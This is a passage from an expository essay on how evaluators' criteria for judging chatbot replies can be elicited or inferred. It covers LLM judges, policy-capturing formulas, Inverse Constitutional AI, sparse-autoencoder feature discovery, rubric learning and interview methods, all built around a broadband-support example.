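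As participants tried to get the judge to agree with them, they also tended to make their criteria too specific. One criterion for a good summary was that it described a dress worn by Vivien Leigh and gave the price and date. This worked for an article about the sale of that dress but would fail summaries of other articles. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people outputs from several tasks of the same kind before they settle on their criteria.

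Some participants changed the verdict they had said they expected, often because the LLM judge's explanation persuaded them. Agreement between a person and the judge is therefore hard to interpret, since it can rise either because the person wrote a better criterion or because they changed their mind.

The reviewer may have been right to change her verdict. One participant said the judge applied his own criterion more accurately than he did. But explanations can persuade people whether or not the explanations are right. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that people rated an answer's plausibility differently when they read a language model's arguments for or against it. The broadband company should record its reviewer's verdict before showing her the judge's explanation, and keep both verdicts if she changes hers.

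### How often do verdicts change?

These studies describe how criteria change but not how many verdicts change with them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often verdicts change. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when they had first rated one reply slightly better than when they had rated it much better.

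Experts can be inconsistent as well. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores they collected, and these percentages could come from as few as eight.

Neither result shows that criteria drifted, since people with no firm preference would also give different answers on two occasions. To measure drift, researchers could have two groups repeat the same judgements a week apart, with only one group grading other outputs in between. If the group that graded changed more of its verdicts than the other, and the changes matched its revised criteria, grading would be the likely cause.

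### Discovering a criterion or making one up

Suppose the broadband company's reviewer first objects to "thank you for your patience" on a Tuesday. She may have always disliked the phrase in this situation but not thought of it when she wrote her list. In that case, the replies she approved on Monday contain mistakes, and the company should correct them. Or she may have formed the rule in response to Tuesday's reply. Then Monday's grades accurately record what she wanted that day, and she has to decide whether the new rule is an improvement.

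The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. Much of his evidence came from preference reversals. In a typical experiment, people consider two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the first bet but set a higher selling price for the second. If their preferences were fixed, they should favor the same bet both times. One explanation is that people give more weight to the prizes when naming a price, because both are amounts of money.

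Asking evaluators for criteria may also draw their attention to different things than asking them for grades. A reviewer may think of accuracy and length when she lists her criteria, but react mostly to tone when she reads a reply. If Slovic is right, she may have no earlier, truer preference that would settle whether the list or the reaction is correct.

Each explanation seems to fit some of the cases. The dietitian who ruled out carb cycling probably disapproved of it already and hadn't expected a model to recommend it. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns probably had no view on how many exceptions to allow until they saw some. They may also have lowered their standard to one the model could meet, which a company would want to know before adopting the new rule.

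An experiment could help show whether people discover criteria they already hold or construct them while grading. Two groups would grade the same outputs in opposite orders, revising their criteria as they went. Similar final lists would suggest that people discover their criteria, while lists influenced by the outputs each group saw first would suggest that they construct them.

A constructed criterion can still be a good one. Shankar and colleagues compare evaluators with courts, whose standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving. Courts make this tolerable by publishing their reasons and explaining departures from earlier decisions. The broadband company could similarly date each change to its criteria, keep the output that prompted it, and regrade a sample of older replies under the new rule.

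### Does giving reasons change the judgement?

Asking people for their criteria may also change their verdicts. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for *Consumer Reports*. Some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The average correlation between students' ratings and the trained tasters' ranking was 0.55 for students who gave no reasons and only 0.11 for those who did. Wilson and Schooler think that writing reasons drew students' attention to features that were easy to put into words, and that they then rated the jams by those features.

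Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of whether students knew what they liked. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues instead measured how satisfied students were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Students who had to explain their likes and dislikes before choosing tended to pick a different kind of poster than students who did not, and they were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

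Describing something can also make it harder to recognise, an effect that Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler called "verbal overshadowing". In their 1990 study, 38% of people who had spent five minutes describing a bank robber they saw on video could pick him out of a line-up, compared with 64% of people who had done something else.

In a 2014 replication by Victoria Alogna and colleagues, dozens of laboratories followed the same procedure. When people described the robber 20 minutes after the video, they were 16 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who gave no description. When they described him right after the video, the difference was only 4 points. The effect seems to be real, but it is smaller than the original experiment suggested and depends heavily on timing. It may be weaker still for someone judging a chatbot's reply, who can reread the text and doesn't have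 to remember a face.

These results suggest collecting the verdict before the reasons, so that giving reasons can't change the verdict. But people can also invent reasons for a choice after making it, as they did in the choice-blindness experiments. A company that mainly needs the verdicts, for example to train a reward model, should therefore ask for them first and treat the reasons as suggestions to test.

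Evaluators' reasons can be useful for quality control even if they don't accurately explain what caused the choice. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers had to support each choice between two excerpts with two or three sentences based on the text. The researchers flagged readers whose reasons were generic, off topic or at odds with their choices. They also cite evidence that written reasons make labels more reliable. Because all the readers had to give reasons, the study can't show whether doing so changed their choices.

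### Rating one quality at a time

Scoring a fixed list of qualities has a better record than thinking up reasons. In a 1995 review, James Conway, Robert Jako and Deborah Goodman combined 111 estimates of how well job interviewers agree with one another. Interviewers agreed more when they asked standard questions and scored the answers in a standard way. Making several separate ratings helped when a formula combined them, but there was no evidence that it helped when interviewers combined them in their heads.

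Rating features separately can also capture knowledge that an overall rating misses. In 1972 Hillel Einhorn had doctors examine biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease and rate several features of each, then its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the ratings of separate features did. The doctors could evidently recognize features that mattered but could not combine them into a predictive overall rating.

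More ratings are not always better. In Wilson and Schooler's second experiment, some students rated every piece of information about a set of university courses before choosing among them. Their choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who chose without rating the information. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating everything made the courses seem more alike.

Evaluators must also be able to tell the criteria apart. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who confused and merged the criteria for judging chatbots' answers, even after the researchers presented them as questions. Some judged an answer's credibility by how many sources it cited, without considering whether the sources were real or relevant. Over the first two rounds, the evaluators became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate.

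Rating each criterion separately can also lead reviewers to agree on a mistake. Two reviewers who score only correctness, courtesy and length will both give a high score to a reply that ignores an engineer's missed visit.

### Do stated criteria help a model imitate an expert?

If written criteria capture how an expert judges, a model given those criteria should predict the expert's scores better than one without them. Lin and colleagues tested this with nine experts, three language processing researchers and six people from the IT industry. The experts had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents, rating qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later completed a questionnaire about their professional background, how they decided on scores for each quality, and their reasoning about some example proposals.

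Lin and colleagues tried to make LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, score proposals as a particular expert would. They used AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters. Such methods usually correct facts that a model has wrong. They edited the model with a few scored examples and either the expert's background alone, the background and stated criteria, or the background, criteria and reasoning. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

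The table gives the percentage of scores that the model matched.

| Expert | Background alone | With criteria | With criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| B | 31.9 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| C | 23.3 | 20.9 | 23.3 |
| D | 20.3 | 20.3 | 15.6 |
| E | 22.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| F | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| G | 31.7 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| H | 34.4 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| I | 38.6 | 34.3 | 25.7 |

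Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by an average of about 3 percentage points across all nine. Adding the reasoning as well brought the average loss to about 5 points. If the criteria made no real difference, and gains and losses were equally likely, at least seven of the eight experts whose accuracy changed would show losses only about 3.5% of the time. But this calculation treats the experts as independent tests, and all nine results came from the same model and method. The experts also had an average of only about 49 test proposals each, so some of the smaller losses may reflect just a few scores.

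Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on tacit knowledge, which their written criteria left out. They also point out that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may be rationalisations. If the experts' standards had changed in the meantime, the criteria could accurately describe their new standards and still poorly explain their earlier scores.

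Missing information would explain why criteria failed to help, but it doesn't fully explain why they made predictions worse. The model may have been unable to use the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers reversed the meaning of criteria for judging replies in health conversations, without changing the replies. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge did so for only 16.8% of replies from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain results this low.

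AlphaEdit is also an unusual way to give a model criteria. A company would normally put them in an LLM judge's prompt, which Lin and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't add an equally long but unrelated text, which would have shown whether the extra length was part of the problem.

The model's poor results for some qualities may have little to do with tacit knowledge. Its average accuracy was between 33% and 36% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better than 4% on any scale with up to 24 levels, so the model probably scored proposals systematically higher or lower than the experts did. Lin and colleagues argue that the easier qualities can be judged from the proposal's text. But they had earlier listed market size among the qualities that often require outside knowledge, so they may have come up with this explanation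 after seeing the results.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding criteria doesn't always help, but weak evidence about how much experts leave unsaid. A stronger test would be to give one expert's written criteria to a second expert and see how well she could reproduce the first expert's scores. If she did well and the model did badly, that would suggest the criteria were adequate and the model had applied them badly.

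Examples helped the model more than descriptions did. Before any editing, the model matched an average of 16.1% of the experts' scores, and editing it with a single scored example raised this to 21.7%. The average gain from one example ranged from 2.5 to 8 points, depending on the example. Accuracy peaked at 25.4% after six examples and then fluctuated.

### When to write criteria down

The evidence favours written criteria for qualities that an evaluator can point to in the output and that other people understand in the same way, such as whether an appointment time is correct. A reviewer loses little by writing down such a criterion, and code or an LLM judge can then check every reply against it. She should read a varied set of replies before writing her list of criteria, and expect to revise it.

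Written criteria are riskier for something like a decent apology. The reviewer may write "apologises for the inconvenience" because that is the closest she can get to describing what she means. To test whether her list misses something, the company can have a colleague grade 50 new replies using only the list, while the reviewer grades them without it. If the colleague approves replies that she rejects, they should reread those replies together. They may find a missing criterion or a fact about the customer that the colleague couldn't see. The reviewer may also find that she now prefers the colleague's verdict, in which case the list has improved her judgement.

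The company should run this test before it requires the reviewer to use the rubric. If she has to score correctness, courtesy and next steps before giving a verdict, she may start approving replies that thank angry customers for their patience. Her verdicts would then agree with the rubric, and the company would have no record that she used to object to such replies.

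## Can criteria be recovered from the judgements themselves?

Asking the reviewer for her criteria might change how she judges, so the company could instead study the thousands of verdicts it already has. It could use a formula or a language model to find what separates the replies she approved from the ones she rejected, and treat the result as her criteria. Psychologists tried a version of this in the 1960s and found that formulas fitted to people's judgements often made better predictions than the people themselves.

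### Formulas that beat the judge they copy

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg could check the ratings because every patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. He used policy capturing to fit a weighted formula of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, then compared how well the formulas and the psychologists told the two groups of patients apart.

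Goldberg fitted the formulas without using the diagnoses, yet 25 of the 29 matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist each one imitated. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had 0.31. When he fitted each formula to only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, the formula was still more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time.

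Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same patient differently on two days, and this random error can only make the ratings less accurate. The formula applies the psychologist's weights in the same way every time. It also throws away anything a weighted sum can't express, such as a score that matters only when another score is high. Whether the formula wins depends on which effect is larger:

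$$r_{\text{formula}} - r_{\text{judge}} = \underbrace{G R_e(1-R_s)}_{\text{gain}} - \underbrace{C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}}_{\text{loss}}$$

Here $R_s$ is the correlation between the formula and the judge's ratings, and $R_e$ is the correlation between the best possible weighted sum and the diagnoses. $G$ measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with that best one. $C$ measures the accuracy of the part of the judge's ratings that the formula can't reproduce. For the typical psychologist, $R_s$ was 0.77, $R_e$ was 0.46, $G$ was 0.68 and $C$ was 0.08, so the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05. The psychologists had some useful judgement that the formulas missed, but the errors that came with it outweighed it.

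Averaging removes random error too. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A company with several reviewers might therefore do better to average their verdicts than to model any one reviewer, if they can all read every reply.

A formula can also predict well with the wrong weights. Goldberg reports that adding three of the questionnaire scores and subtracting two others, with equal weights, gave a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.46 for the best possible weights on all 11 scores. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that formulas with equal weights tend to predict better than expert intuition. If very different weights predict about equally well, a formula's success is poor evidence that its weights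 describe what mattered to the judge.

The broadband company has the further difficulty of having no diagnosis to check against. When the reviewer's judgement differs from a formula's result on a Friday afternoon, she may be tired, or she may have noticed something the formula leaves out. Showing her the same reply again a month later would help the company tell which.

### Asking a language model for principles

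Goldberg started with 11 numbers for each patient. Chatbot replies don't come with numbers, so someone has to decide what to measure, and researchers now use language models to suggest possible measures.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of replies and a record of which reply people preferred. A language model reads each pair and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs, choosing one reply or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce people's choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. The best few form a short "constitution".

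Findeis and colleagues tested the constitutions by giving them to a language model and having it predict choices that the program hadn't seen. On AlpacaEval, a public dataset of preferences between replies, constitutions based on 65 choices did about as well as no constitution at all. This result is weak evidence about the method, because the model's own preferences already matched most of the evaluators' choices. The researchers therefore reversed every label. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one, so the constitutions did contain information from the data. They may not have contained much detail, however, because simply reversing GPT-4o's choices without a constitution would have matched about 73%.

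GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, did no better than chance with the same constitutions. A constitution's score therefore depends partly on the model that applies it, so a low score doesn't prove that the principles are wrong.

The method seems more useful for finding particular habits among evaluators. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles, picked out suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 choices from three datasets. A principle favouring numbered lists matched people's choices in 73% of the cases where it applied in AlpacaEval, 62% in Chatbot Arena and 72% in PRISM. A principle favouring "overly lengthy" replies applied to nearly every pair but matched only 52% to 58% of choices.

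### Finding the features before naming them

A language model that reads one pair of replies at a time will suggest reasons that seem sensible for that pair, but it may miss a pattern that shows up only across thousands of pairs. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the patterns statistically and then name them. They turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from a set of 32 features, using about four for any one pair.

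A language model then looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the replies differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't fit. Finally, a regression estimates how much each remaining feature changes a reply's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

An earlier tool, HypotheSAEs, first selects the features that best predict an outcome and then has a language model name only those, according to *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026). Movva and colleagues instead name all the features first. This also shows what a dataset can measure, since choices can't reveal a preference about something that never differs between the two replies.

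Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets and found that evaluators' preferences conflicted from one dataset to another. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Reddit users liked slang and jokes, while evaluators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked them. Developers who combine such datasets may be training a model on contradictory criteria without knowing it.

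They may also find a criterion and decide to overrule it. When the researchers relabelled LMArena examples in which voters had preferred harmful replies to refusals, safety results on a standard test of reward models improved by 37%, with no loss of overall performance.

The named features predicted choices moderately well. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, they averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. The features captured about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The researchers had excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to reflect whether an answer is right. If the broadband reviewer checks the appointment time before anything else, this method would probably not reveal it.

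### Working from a few dozen ratings

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program for developers who have fewer than 100 ratings, often just a thumbs up or down. A language model reads a description of the task and some feedback, then writes 17 candidate LLM judges, most of which grade a single criterion. The program adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics and narrows the pool to the most relevant. It then uses regression to weight them by how well they correlate with people's ratings. The developer gets a short list of metrics with their weights.

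The researchers compared the resulting scores with people's ratings on five tasks, using Kendall's correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. With the model Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics reached 0.38 on descriptions of Amazon products, against 0.27 for an LLM judge that had only the instructions given to human raters. A correlation of 0.38 means that two rankings without ties put 69% of pairs in the same order. On the other four tasks, AutoMetrics beat the best alternative by about 0.02 or less.

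With GPT-4o-mini, the method failed on travel plans, scoring −0.03 while the plain LLM judge scored 0.20. Neither figure is precise, because only 72 plans were rated and the scores varied a lot between runs. But a developer with a similar number of ratings would face the same uncertainty.

### Learning a rubric from comments

A thumbs down contains very little information. Reviewers of longer documents often provide more by highlighting a passage and commenting on it. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to turn these comments into a rubric that a model can use on new documents.

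A language model drafts a rubric from the comments. Each criterion comes with examples and a description of when it applies, what to point out and how it differs from similar criteria. The model then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each highlighted passage and lists the criteria it used. An LLM judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10 against the real comment. The model revises the rubric based on the mismatches, and the cycle runs for ten rounds. The researchers keep the version that does best on a separate set of documents and test it on a third set.

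They compared this with two simpler approaches. In one, the model predicted comments without a rubric, and in the other it saw three comments the reviewers had made on similar passages. The table gives the average scores on new documents.

| Source of the comments | No rubric | Three similar comments | Learned rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reviewing research proposals | 3.00 | 3.05 | 3.42 |
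| People reviewing essays | 7.98 | 8.39 | 8.71 |
| A language model (average of seven tasks) | 2.16 | 3.48 | 4.60 |

Across all nine tasks, the learned rubric raised the average from 2.90 to 4.93, but most of that gain came from the seven tasks without human comments. For those, a language model wrote the comments from existing rubrics, so the method had to recover criteria that somebody had already put into words. That is much easier than recovering criteria an expert has never stated. The average gain was 2.4 points on these seven tasks and about 0.6 on the two with human comments. The result for research proposals is especially uncertain because one reviewer wrote all the comments and the test set contained only three proposals.

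The method did sometimes uncover a more exact criterion. The proposal reviewer had objected that a student's plan to recruit 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals for a bachelor's thesis seemed unrealistic. Under the initial rubric, this was a missing detail, and the model had to ask for more information. The revised rubric also included the study's feasibility as a criterion. It still didn't specify how many professionals a student could realistically recruit, so a model using it would already need that information.

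The model also never had to decide where to comment, because the researchers supplied the highlighted passages. Much of a reviewer's skill lies in noticing which sentences have problems, which these scores don't measure. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the LLM judge's scores against human ones for this task.

### Different criteria, same choices

Two replies usually differ in many ways at once, so a choice between them fits many explanations. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume she wanted small classes and a liberal arts education, but her choice fits equally well with preferring universities that come early in the alphabet.

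Wojtowicz and colleagues use a language model to narrow the possible criteria to plausible ones. The model writes reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into about ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The researchers then fit a preference model to people's choices using only those dimensions. In experiments with 450 people judging dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this model predicted new choices significantly more accurately than one using random dimensions.

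So plausible reasons can be a useful guide to people's choices, but they are a bad guide to the influences people fail to report. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment chose the stockings on the right, and a language model asked to explain their choices would probably have cited the fabric, as the shoppers did. Findeis and colleagues' method has the same weakness because it can test only the principles that a language model generated. The sparse autoencoder depends less on plausibility, but it can't find the effect either if nobody records the order of the stockings.

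Some explanations will also fit by luck. Findeis and colleagues wrote a personal constitution for one Chatbot Arena user from only nine choices and kept none back for testing. A principle unrelated to a user's preferences has about a 2% chance of matching at least eight of nine choices, so if a program tries 100 such principles, about two will fit that well. Testing on new choices quickly rules these out.

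Judgements alone won't separate criteria that always occur together. Suppose the replies that offer to make a booking are also the longest. "Prefers long replies" and "prefers an offer to book" will then predict the reviewer's choices equally well for as long as the company uses the same chatbot. AutoMetrics is particularly prone to this problem because its form of regression weights each metric by how closely that metric alone follows the ratings. A metric for length would get a large weight even if it added nothing to a metric for offers to book, and a chatbot trained on the weighted metrics could learn to pad its replies.

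Movva and colleagues control for length in their regression, but this isn't always right either. If readers like long replies because they contain more useful detail, controlling for length also removes some of the effect of detail. They also point out that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices. A developer can therefore use correlations to predict what a reward model will learn from the data, but needs more evidence to find out what the evaluators care about.

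These methods can infer the wrong criterion when the data lack context. In the earlier example, the reviewer preferred a short reply for the 80% of customers with a routine problem and a longer one, offering a manager's call, for the 20% whose engineer never came. If the data contain only the replies, any of these methods could conclude that she prefers short ones. That principle would correctly predict 80% of her choices, including choices about new customers, but the company would not learn from it that missed visits matter. Recording whether the engineer came would let the same methods find the real pattern.

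Even when a method finds a real pattern, the language model's description of it can be misleading. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, Movva and colleagues found that replies emphasising "sustainability & eco-friendly options" were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The evaluators may not care about the environment, or they may have disliked replies that brought it up when the user had asked about something else. The method can't easily separate these explanations because its features come from the replies alone, without the users' questions. A company that copied the description into a rubric could penalise good answers to people who had asked for eco-friendly options.

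### Testing a recovered criterion

The usual test of a criterion is whether it predicts the reviewer's verdicts on new cases, and a criterion that fails isn't worth keeping. The test is more demanding if the new cases come from a different source. The broadband company could take replies from another chatbot, one whose short replies also offer to make bookings, and see which principle still predicts the reviewer's choices. It could also compare the predictions of the whole list of criteria with those of a model trained directly on her verdicts, which would show how much the list leaves out.

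The company could also show the reviewer the criterion and ask whether she agrees with it. Wojtowicz and colleagues did something similar, showing people what the model had inferred from each choice and letting them correct it. They found that the corrections could further improve predictions of new choices, which suggests that people can tell a system something about their preferences that it had not learned from their choices.

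Agreement alone is weaker evidence, since people will defend a choice they never made and may accept a plausible criterion just as readily. Movva and colleagues' results show why such a test needs a comparison. An LLM judge found that 60% of evaluators' written explanations matched at least one of the features the researchers' method had found in that pair of replies, but 33% matched when the researchers substituted features that were absent from the pair. The company could likewise mix the reviewer's recovered criteria with some taken from a colleague's verdicts. If she accepts her colleague's as often as her own, her agreement is little evidence of how she judges. It may still help the company decide what the rubric should contain, because a reviewer can endorse a standard she has not been following.

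To find out whether a feature affects the reviewer's judgement, the company has to change that feature and leave everything else alone. Ryan and colleagues do something similar by having a language model make outputs worse and checking that their metrics' scores fall, but this tests the metrics, not the people who supplied the ratings. The company could take 40 replies that thank customers for their patience and make a second version of each, replacing the thanks with a neutral sentence of the same length, because deleting the thanks would also shorten the reply. The reviewer would judge the two versions weeks apart, mixed in with other work, so that she didn't notice the comparison.

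Half of the 40 replies should go to customers whose engineer never came. If the reviewer rejects the thanks only for those customers, "avoid thanking customers for their patience" is the wrong criterion, even if it predicted many of her verdicts. The right criterion depends on whether the engineer came, and the chatbot can follow it only with access to the customer's account.

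## How can a system ask for what people cannot state?

In the 1970s, the builders of expert systems had the same problem as the broadband company. An expert system is a program that uses a large set of if–then rules to draw conclusions, such as which infection a patient probably has given certain test results. Specialists had to supply the rules, and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped build several of these systems, called this step the bottleneck in building them. Specialists who solved problems well often couldn't state the rules they used.

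Programmers got further by asking about specific cases. Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a program to help doctors correct the medical system MYCIN. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion about a patient, TEIRESIAS traced the conclusion back through the rules behind it and asked the doctor which rule was wrong or missing. The doctor only had to find the fault in one chain of reasoning, rather than explain how to diagnose infections in general.

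Other programmers borrowed the repertory grid from the psychologist George Kelly. The interviewer picks three cases and asks how two are alike but different from the third. The broadband reviewer might look at three replies and say that two "sound like us" and the third "sounds like a form". This distinction is vague, but it is her own, and a supervisor can ask her to sort more replies by it.

### Asking about one incident

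Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described a fuller procedure, the critical decision method, in 1989. The interviewer asks a specialist for one real incident in which her skill made a difference and lets her tell it without interruption. They then go back over it, build a timeline and mark the points where somebody else might have acted differently. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she knew and what she was trying to achieve. Finally, the interviewer asks whether she would have done the same if particular details had been different.

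Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a fire lieutenant who took his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire, felt uneasy and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Under questioning, he recalled that the room had been too hot for a small kitchen fire, that the fire had been oddly quiet and that water had not subdued it. The fire was in a basement he hadn't known about.

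The story shows that a person may report much more about one incident than about their skill in general. It doesn't prove that the quiet made him leave. He had had time to work out an explanation, and questions about what he heard could have suggested one. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter's 1993 interviews with neonatal intensive care nurses are more convincing because the nurses' accounts can be tested. The nurses described signs of infection in premature babies, including some that the medical literature of the time did not list, and hospitals can check such signs against the babies who turn out to be infected. The broadband company has no independent test for a bad apology, so it has to check what its reviewer says against her later verdicts.

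### What each kind of feedback demands

Interviews are expensive, and most companies collect simpler feedback. The usual forms differ in how much work they take and what kind of ability they require.

| Form | What the evaluator has to do | What the company learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | Recognise whether a reply will do | Where her threshold lies | Which feature decided it |
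| Choice between two | Recognise the better reply | Their order | Whether either is good enough |
| Ratings by dimension | Apply somebody's list of qualities | A score for each quality | Anything missing from the list |
| Marked passages | Find the place that bothers her | Where the trouble is | What is wrong there, or what the reply left out |
| Edits | Repair the reply | The trouble spot and an acceptable alternative | Why she changed it |
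| Demonstration | Write a good reply herself | A complete acceptable reply | Which of its features matter |
| Written critique | Put her objection into words | A reason, and perhaps a fact about the customer | Grounds she is unaware of or cannot describe |

Only the critique requires a reviewer to know and state her reasons. If she "just wouldn't send" a reply, she may have nothing to write in a comment box but still be able to fix the reply in twenty seconds. Marking passages is poorly suited to her complaint because the problem is a missing apology, which she can't highlight.

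*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey posted in August that has not been peer reviewed, estimated how much each form of feedback adds. It used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several people compare the same two replies, score the difference and explain their judgments in writing. One person's choice provided most of the available information about which reply the majority preferred. That person's score and written comments added only a little.

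This is weaker evidence against written comments than it sounds. Each person's choice is one of the votes that make up the majority, so it was bound to predict the majority well. The survey also reduced each comment to 384 numbers and fed them to a simple classifier, which may have lost much of the detail. The comments carried about 0.9 bits of information about how strongly people preferred a reply (one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question), while comments shuffled among annotators carried none. The survey concludes that binary choices are enough to establish a general direction, but that locating an error or expressing a requirement takes richer feedback. The reviewer's employer already knows which replies she rejects, so it needs that richer feedback.

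### When more detailed ratings backfire

Ratings by dimension seem a sensible compromise because the evaluator gives several numbers and doesn't have to write anything. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited its prompt and a particular use, such as a T-shirt or a slide. They trained one reward model directly on the average rating. Other models first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was bright, distorted or funny, and then combined them into an overall score.

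The model trained on the single rating predicted people's ratings of new images better than the detailed model did. One possible cause is that another AI model supplied the attribute scores and may have scored the images differently than people would. Another is that averaging across uses hid context, since a picture that suits a T-shirt may not suit a slide. When Collins and colleagues asked people to compare the images that the two kinds of reward model picked, the difference disappeared. People preferred the single-rating model's choice 26% of the time and the detailed model's 25%, and were otherwise unsure.

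A second experiment tested whether the choice of attributes was to blame. The researchers invented a rule that judged images only by whether they were photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes did better than one trained on the overall verdict alone. Adding the other attributes helped little, and training on the wrong ones sharply reduced performance. Detailed ratings therefore help if the company already knows what matters to its evaluators, but here the company is still trying to find that out.

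Asking about separate qualities also takes longer. People took an average of 53 seconds to choose which of two images they preferred overall. Judging the pair on each of the eight image qualities took between 13 and 56 seconds, or just over three minutes for all eight. Much of that time produced no useful answer. For example, when asked which image was funnier, people were unsure 99% of the time.

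### Letting a model ask the questions

A system can choose each question based on the last answer, instead of fixing the list of qualities in advance. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes in one of three ways: it asked open questions ("What hobbies or activities do you enjoy?"), asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for the person to judge. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the same person's answers to new cases.

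The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For comparison, some wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted. Predictions based on answers to GPT-4's questions were better than those based on the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in every comparison, though the advantages were statistically significant only for articles and email addresses. Participants found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

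The clearest case of someone misstating their own criterion comes from the email task, where one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information about those people, although Li and colleagues allow that this could be noise. A borderline case would have exposed the participant's mistake at once, because they only had to look at the address and say yes.

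The researchers also checked whether the questions had changed people's minds. For each test case, they compared the share of people who said "yes" after answering GPT-4's questions with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and found no systematic difference. This check would have caught questions that pushed everyone the same way, but it could easily have missed questions that pushed one person towards yes and another towards no, which could well happen when each person gets a different conversation.

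Current models have surpassed GPT-4 and probably ask better questions, but they still have to identify the right fact to ask about. A model that sees only customers' messages may ask the reviewer many questions about tone and length before it asks whether an engineer failed to turn up.

### Learning from corrections

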